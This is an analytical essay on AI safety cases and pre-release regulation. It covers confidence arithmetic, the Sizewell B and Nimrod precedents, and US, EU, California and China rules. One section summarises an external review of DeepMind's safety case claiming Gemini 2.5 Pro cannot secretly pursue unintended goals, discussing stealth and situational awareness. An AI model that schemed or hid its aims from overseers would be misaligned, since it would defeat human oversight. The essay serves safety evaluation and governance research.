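The hazard is that the model helps someone with technical skills but no security training find flaws in a power grid's software as well as a junior security worker could. The proxy test, a safer stand-in for the real task, is a set of 200 hacking puzzles.

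| Step | What the developer reports | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | This is the easiest route to serious harm through hacking | Its experts have not missed an easier one |
| Proxy test | Junior security workers solve 30% of the puzzles | Success on puzzles predicts success against real systems |
| Score | The model solves 10%, with an upper bound of 15% | The testers chose and marked the puzzles fairly |
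| Elicitation | The testers gave the model tools and extra training until its score stopped rising | Nobody else could get much more out of it today |
| Margin | If later tools raised the score by half, the upper bound would be 22.5% | Later tools won't raise it by more |

The 15% is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, where the 95% is a coverage rate. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of puzzles, but not for the possibility that an assumption in the last column is wrong.

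Each assumption could be wrong. Goemans and colleagues point out that commercial pressure might lead testers to choose tasks their model does badly on, and that a government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws the testers have never seen. They suggest conservative limits to allow for such improvements. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the people looking for ways to misuse the model must be able to compete with its eventual users.

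The template also has to cover new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance. For these, the developer has to promise to notice attacks after release and quickly take the model offline. Taking it offline would lose the developer money, and would be impossible if the model's weights were open.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose the regulator is 95% sure of each of the five assumptions in the table, where 95% is the probability that a claim is true. If the assumptions are independent and the argument needs all of them, the probability that it holds is

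> 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

If the assumptions are related, the probability that all five hold could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if no two can fail together, because the 5% doubts then add up to 25%, and 95% if either all five hold or all five fail.

To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the regulator would have to be about 99% sure of each independent assumption. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* did the same calculation for an expanded fragment of the hacking template and found that each of its seven components needed about 99.3% confidence for the fragment to reach 95%. A complete safety case would have many more components.

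The 77% is the probability that the argument holds, not the probability that the model is safe. The model might still be safe even if an assumption is wrong. If it were safe in 80% of such cases, the overall probability that it is safe would be 77% plus 80% of the remaining 23%, or about 95%. But the regulator would need a reason from outside the safety case to believe the 80%, because the safety case's argument fails in those cases.

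Multiplying probabilities also rewards developers for leaving out assumptions. A developer that writes down ten assumptions will usually get a lower figure than one that makes the same ten but mentions only five. The regulator should therefore be suspicious of a short argument that claims a high probability.

A second argument can restore some of the lost confidence. The developer might argue that even if the model could help a hacker, its safeguards would block nearly all requests for that help. If two independent arguments each have a 77% chance of holding, there is a 95% chance that at least one does. If each has five assumptions and they share the one about the hazard, the chance drops to 92%. Adding more arguments can't raise it above 95% while they all depend on that assumption.

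### Why 99% sure supports only one in 100

The claims so far have been either true or false, but many safety claims also contain a probability. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the trouble British nuclear regulators had with one such claim in the early 1990s, when they were licensing the Sizewell B reactor. The reactor's main protection system ran on software, and the original requirement was that it fail no more than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needed it to act).

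The industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported the 1 in 10,000 figure. The regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because the reactor had a simpler backup system that didn't use software. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that reasonable confidence in 1 in 10,000 allowed people to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Nobody had specified how confident the experts were or needed to be.

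Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an expert has a doubt x about the claim that a system's failure probability is at most y. In the worst case that fits this belief, the failure probability is exactly y if the claim is true, and the system fails every time if the claim is false. The overall probability of failure is then

> (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Confidence here means the expert's probability that the claim is true. With 99% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001, so the bound is 0.010099, or about 1 in 100. The table gives the bound for other combinations of confidence and failure probability.

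| Confidence in the claim | Claim: 1 in 1,000 | Claim: 1 in 10,000 | Claim: 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 91 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 910 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |

In the top row, the developer makes its claim a thousand times stronger, but the bound hardly changes. Once y is much smaller than x, almost all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. The reasoning at Sizewell would have needed 99.91% confidence in a claim of 1 in 10,000 to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. If an AI developer's argument has a 77% chance of holding, the doubt is 23%, so by this method the developer can't support any limit below 23%, however good its test results are.

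Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be much use in practice by itself, because people would soon notice a system that fails every time. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the bound is about 1 in 95. After only 50 demands without a failure, it improves to about 1 in 1,750. These tests have to represent real use, and someone has to notice every failure.

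This could help with frequent events, such as harmful answers to ordinary requests, but much less with catastrophes. If the claim is about the chance that a release leads to a catastrophe within a year, each year counts as one demand, and the regulator can't observe 50 years before deciding. Tests without failures also don't reduce the doubt about whether the tests represent real use.

A developer could instead limit the damage that would follow if its argument were wrong. Suppose a mistaken argument would mean a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe rather than a certainty. A regulator who was 99% sure of an argument that the risk is 1 in 10,000 would then put the overall risk at about 1 in 5,000. A staged release might justify a figure like 1 in 100, but the regulator would need separate evidence for it, such as proof that the developer can detect misuse and cut off access in time.

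Members of an official study group on nuclear software, set up after Sizewell B, suggested adding a principle of "as confident as reasonably practicable" to the British principle for risk, "as low as reasonably practicable". Bishop and colleagues reported that nobody had taken up the suggestion by 2011. It would suit AI, where further effort would often be better spent on improving the safety argument than on running another million tests.

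### Estimating the doubt

Someone still has to supply the 95% for each assumption. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses a method called Assurance 2.0, developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer builds the argument for safety, looks for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and decides whether it can accept the doubts that remain. It gives each claim a probability and combines them only after checking the logic.

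The method also separates how probable a claim is from how much the evidence adds. If a regulator was 90% sure before a test that a model couldn't hack, and is 92% sure afterwards, its confidence is high, but nearly all of it comes from what it believed before the test.

The paper cites interviews in which 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of putting figures on confidence and only one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise against relying on the final figure. They would use the numbers to compare versions of an argument or to find its weakest part. This seems sensible, since a regulator can learn that the proxy test is the main problem without knowing whether its probability is 70% or 80%.

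Researchers have tried several ways to make the estimates less arbitrary. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Working alone at first, each expert gives a best guess and a range, answering questions in an order meant to reduce overconfidence.

Structure doesn't remove all the errors. In the ransomware exercise described earlier, from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third of its size. Another gave the same answer whether the AI could do easy tasks or hard ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 272 experts on AI risks in general, found that they disagreed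 sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, the figure a regulator most needs to be reliable.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried replacing the experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing a role such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of a human forecasting site. The panel then judged eight defeaters in the hacking template and gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being justified.

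When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the estimates typically varied by only four to seven percentage points. But those estimates came from copies of one model, which may all make the same mistake. Some models can also be more lenient than others. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) collected 960 AI-written reviews of safety arguments and found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the least severe of the four models tested, so a developer that could choose its own AI reviewer might choose a lenient one.

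*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. It proposes a written record for each doubt, giving the reason for raising it, the assumptions behind it and how much it could weaken the argument. A developer that dismisses a doubt has to explain why. A regulator would probably learn more from a list of dismissed doubts than from a single percentage.

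### Six people review Gemini 2.5 Pro

In a published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The company claims that a model could do this only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation well enough, and tests suggest that Gemini doesn't meet both conditions.

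Barrett and colleagues (2026) describe an outside review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument, but found that it had not defined "severe harm" or described the system and its surroundings in enough detail. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research.

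They also attacked the claim about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike passed through ordinary controls and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. An AI model with similar access might therefore do severe harm without stealth.

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini was less stealthy than the most skilled humans on the company's own tests. The same scores gave only weak support for the claim that it was less stealthy in real use, which is what a regulator would care about. The results for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

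The review's main text gives no probability for any of these claims. The reviewers considered the necessary inputs highly subjective, and much of the evidence overlapped. They worked partly alone and partly as a group, but the main text doesn't report how closely their judgments agreed. We therefore don't know whether a second team of six would have reached the same verdict. A regulator could test this fairly easily by giving one safety case to several teams and comparing their answers before the teams talk to each other.

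### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. The aircraft had a safety case, which should have identified the danger.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork.

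The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. An AI developer that wants to release a model has an even stronger motive to do this, since it has spent a great deal on the model and rivals may be about to release theirs. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence.

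The usual reply is to bring in people whose job is to prove the argument wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares them to a prosecutor facing a defence lawyer, and cites an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. The Gemini reviewers set out to show the model was not safe to deploy, and wrote three arguments against the company's case.

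But the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser too. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote it with advice from the defence company QinetiQ. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the ministry accepted BAE's work with little review or challenge. So besides being independent, reviewers need access to the evidence and enough time to examine it, and the regulator has to be willing to refuse approval if the developer can't answer their questions.

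Haddon-Cave also wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "Risk Cases", which Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes as succinct, home-grown and easy to understand. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Renaming the document probably wouldn't have changed much if the people writing it still assumed the aircraft was safe.

AI could make the paperwork problem worse, because a model can now write a fluent safety case that nobody at the company fully understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose testing whether the person who makes the decision can explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say what they don't understand. The researchers designed such tests around a fictional robotics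 company but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

Independent challenge also takes time. The Gemini review took three months, while AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should begin at the start of development, as it does in other industries. Reviewers could then challenge the choice of hazard and proxy test while the model was still in training, leaving only the scores, elicitation and safety margin to check at the end.

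## What governments now require before a model is released

AI mostly doesn't yet have a regulator like the ones in these examples, who can demand evidence and refuse a release. Of the four regimes in the table, only China's generally requires a company to complete a government review before offering a model to the public, and that review is mainly about banned content. None of the four publishes a confidence level, as a coverage rate for its tests or as a required probability that a model is safe.

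| | United States (federal) | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must release wait for permission? | Officially no | No | No | In practice yes, for public services |
| What do the tests cover? | Hacking ability | Four named dangers and any others the developer identifies | Catastrophic risks | Mostly harmful or banned content |
| Who decides? | The developer, though the government has forced a withdrawal | The developer, though the Commission can step in later | The developer | The internet regulator |
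| What standard applies? | A classified one | The developer's own, with a safety margin | The developer's own | Published pass rates |
| Is there a published confidence level? | No | No | No | No |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It is much less demanding than the drug-style approval that Hassett had described a month earlier. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision after consulting other officials. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

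The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order therefore has a capability threshold, but crossing it leads only to a request for access. The order doesn't require a model to achieve any particular result before release, or say what happens if the government finds something alarming. Even the weak American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to refuse a new drug.

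Thirty days is probably enough to run automated hacking tests but too short for most of the slower methods described earlier. The laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks, and the outside review of Gemini's safety case took three months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the thirty-day review may be too short to identify some risks, that the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and that major developers may decline to take part.

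Breaking Defense (2026) describes the order as mostly voluntary but with "no opting-out of the NSA oversight", because the agency will build its tests whether or not companies cooperate. But the order does not require developers to hand over unreleased models. If a developer refused, the NSA might have to wait until the model was on sale to test it.

### A secret standard

The agencies had until 1 August to write the framework that companies would follow. The White House said it had met the deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials shared the main points with a handful of technology companies, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (IAPP, 2026). *A secret AI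 review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under freedom of information law, and the government released 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that nearly all of them were blacked out. The records showed that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions, but almost nothing else. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

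The NSA could publish its rule for deciding which models are covered without publishing the test questions. It could state, for example, that a model is covered if the upper bound on its success rate at expert-level tasks exceeds 20%, and give the coverage rate of that bound. There is a reasonable case for keeping the questions secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and criminals might learn which attacks the government fears most. The FDA publishes the error rate it expects of a drug trial, and knowing that rate doesn't make a trial easier to pass.

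Other critics are more worried about who applies the standard. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers and already have the staff and secure buildings. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

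The FDA also sets and applies standards, but it publishes its guidance and often consults outside advisers in public, so people can see when it departs from its guidance or their advice. The public can't see the NSA's standard or its decision. The research centres would help with technical errors, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

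### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models without relying on the order. The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

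The administration's denial is in Section 3(c) of the order, which states that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is accurate, but it applies only to that section, and a later section preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws. The disclaimer didn't prevent Commerce from acting against Anthropic, because Commerce didn't need the order to do so.

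One forced withdrawal and one request are little evidence of a system. But a developer that has seen a rival lose its best models for 19 days has a strong reason to get the government's agreement before its next release, even if the order calls this voluntary. Conner's description seems to be a fair account of the incentives, if not of the law.

In one respect, the arrangement is worse for developers than formal licensing. A drug company knows roughly what evidence the FDA wants and can challenge a refusal. Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify when a model must be withdrawn or what its developer must show to release it again. The Congressional Research Service describes the withdrawal as a response to a model with advanced hacking abilities, but that description doesn't establish what level of ability would lead to another withdrawal.

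### Auditors by New Year's Eve

In late September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord. It includes independent audits and protections against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published them for the six companies that signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

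*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the requirements for AI companies. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

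The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of its deadlines is tied to a model's release. The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for having any standards in place. If the auditors check each company against its own standards, a company with low standards could pass the audit. The accord may still be useful because it would bring outside auditors into companies that have mostly assessed themselves, but it doesn't give anyone the power to refuse a release.

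### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the models could do large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model.

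The Act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which describes how to decide what level is acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample company policy based mainly on the Code's safety chapter.

Under the Code, the developer divides each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It commits not to release the model unless they all are. The developer must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.

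This is closer to an approval threshold than anything in American federal law, but the developer chooses the threshold and judges whether its own model meets it. The Code also requires a safety margin without specifying its size. Suppose a developer's limit is a 5-point increase in success at some dangerous task, and an uplift study finds an increase of 4 points. The model passes with a 10% margin, which lowers the limit to 4.5 points, but fails with a 50% margin, which lowers it to 2.5. The developer could argue that either margin was appropriate.

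The Code does generally require developers to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Developers also have to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market, though they can sometimes send the full report up to 15 business days later. The report has to justify the decision to release the model, but officials may not see that reasoning until people have started using the model.

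The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, but they replace their models so often that this exception matters less every month.

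In late 2026 the EU has stronger legal powers than the US executive order provides, but they apply mostly after release. Acting after release works much better for a model on a company's servers than for open weights, which the Commission can't recall.

### California's bet on disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

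Nobody in the state government has to agree that the model is safe. The law defines catastrophic harm by its size but lets the company decide what probability of that harm is acceptable. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which isn't much for a firm of this size. A company with a lax framework could follow it and release a dangerous model without breaking this law, although anyone could read the framework and criticise it.

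*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends the approach taken in California's SB 53. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some power to check it. The report argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Its writers expect the evidence disclosed under SB 53 to inform later rules, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, and both companies have an interest in how California applies the law.

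The argument is stronger for AI than for drugs. A regulator that doesn't know how often models cause harm can't choose a sensible prior or a realistic limit, and incident reports would help with both. But according to the report, California still needs better ways to evaluate models and has to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. If they don't, the state will be trusting companies without being able to verify their claims.

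CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same four measures across American state bills and international rules: a safety framework, public disclosure of that framework, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can do all four without anyone else deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### China's published pass marks

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before launching public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, were also testing companies' models by asking them batches of questions.

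TC260-003, a 2024 technical document, sets numerical requirements for the assessment. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including challenges to socialist values, discrimination, and violations of other people's rights. Assessors then draw samples from the company's question banks. A national standard with a similar design took effect in November 2025.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
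|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

The last test is unusual and rather sensible, because it stops a company from passing by making a model that refuses everything. But the pass marks apply to the sample results, with no allowance for chance. Suppose a model has a true rate of answering 5% of the questions it should refuse. On a sample of 300 such questions, it passes if it answers 15 or fewer, which happens about 57% of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, officials would have to allow no more than eight answers. A better model, with a true rate of 3%, would then fail 55% of the time, so officials would also need a larger sample.

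A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward answers, but it would be far too high for instructions that could help someone start an epidemic. The measures govern services offered to the public in mainland China, so it isn't clear that they would stop a company from publishing a model's weights.

China's National Technical Committee 260 produced the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. It warns about automated cyberattacks and models that improve themselves beyond human control, and it includes principles for grading risks and a separate framework for agents. However, its preface presents it as a way to build consensus, not as a new condition for release.

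### Proposals for a stronger gate

The most detailed recent American proposal is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026 without a named author. Under it, NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a common scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. They would check the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

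Independent federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, with full access to facilities and models. They would check safeguards while a model was still being built, which would avoid much of the rush before release and separate the people who set the standard from those who check whether it is met. Military AI would face stricter rules, including independent testing before deployment and possible liability for companies that knowingly hide serious risks.

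The scale draws on biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the germs it handles. Those levels specify locked doors and air filters but set no acceptable chance of a leak. Aviation assigns each severity class a permitted failure rate. The proposal has no equivalent, so it would specify which safeguards a dangerous model needs but not how well they have to work. It also has no provision for an examiner to stop a commercial release.

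Senate negotiators have considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In September, IAPP thought any AI safety law was unlikely to pass before the November elections. Under a power to block, unlike an approval requirement, a company could release a model if officials ran out of time or couldn't prove it was unsafe.

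A bipartisan draft in the House is milder. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists its main provisions as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification organisations. The draft would also restrict state AI rules for three years, so California could lose some of its powers before it has much experience using them.

Britain has a respected testing institute, AISI, but no law requires developers to submit their models to it. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the gaps that Parliament would have to fill, starting with a definition of the harms and of how much risk is acceptable. The other gaps include legal access to models, safety evidence before release, a power to stop dangerous models, and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.
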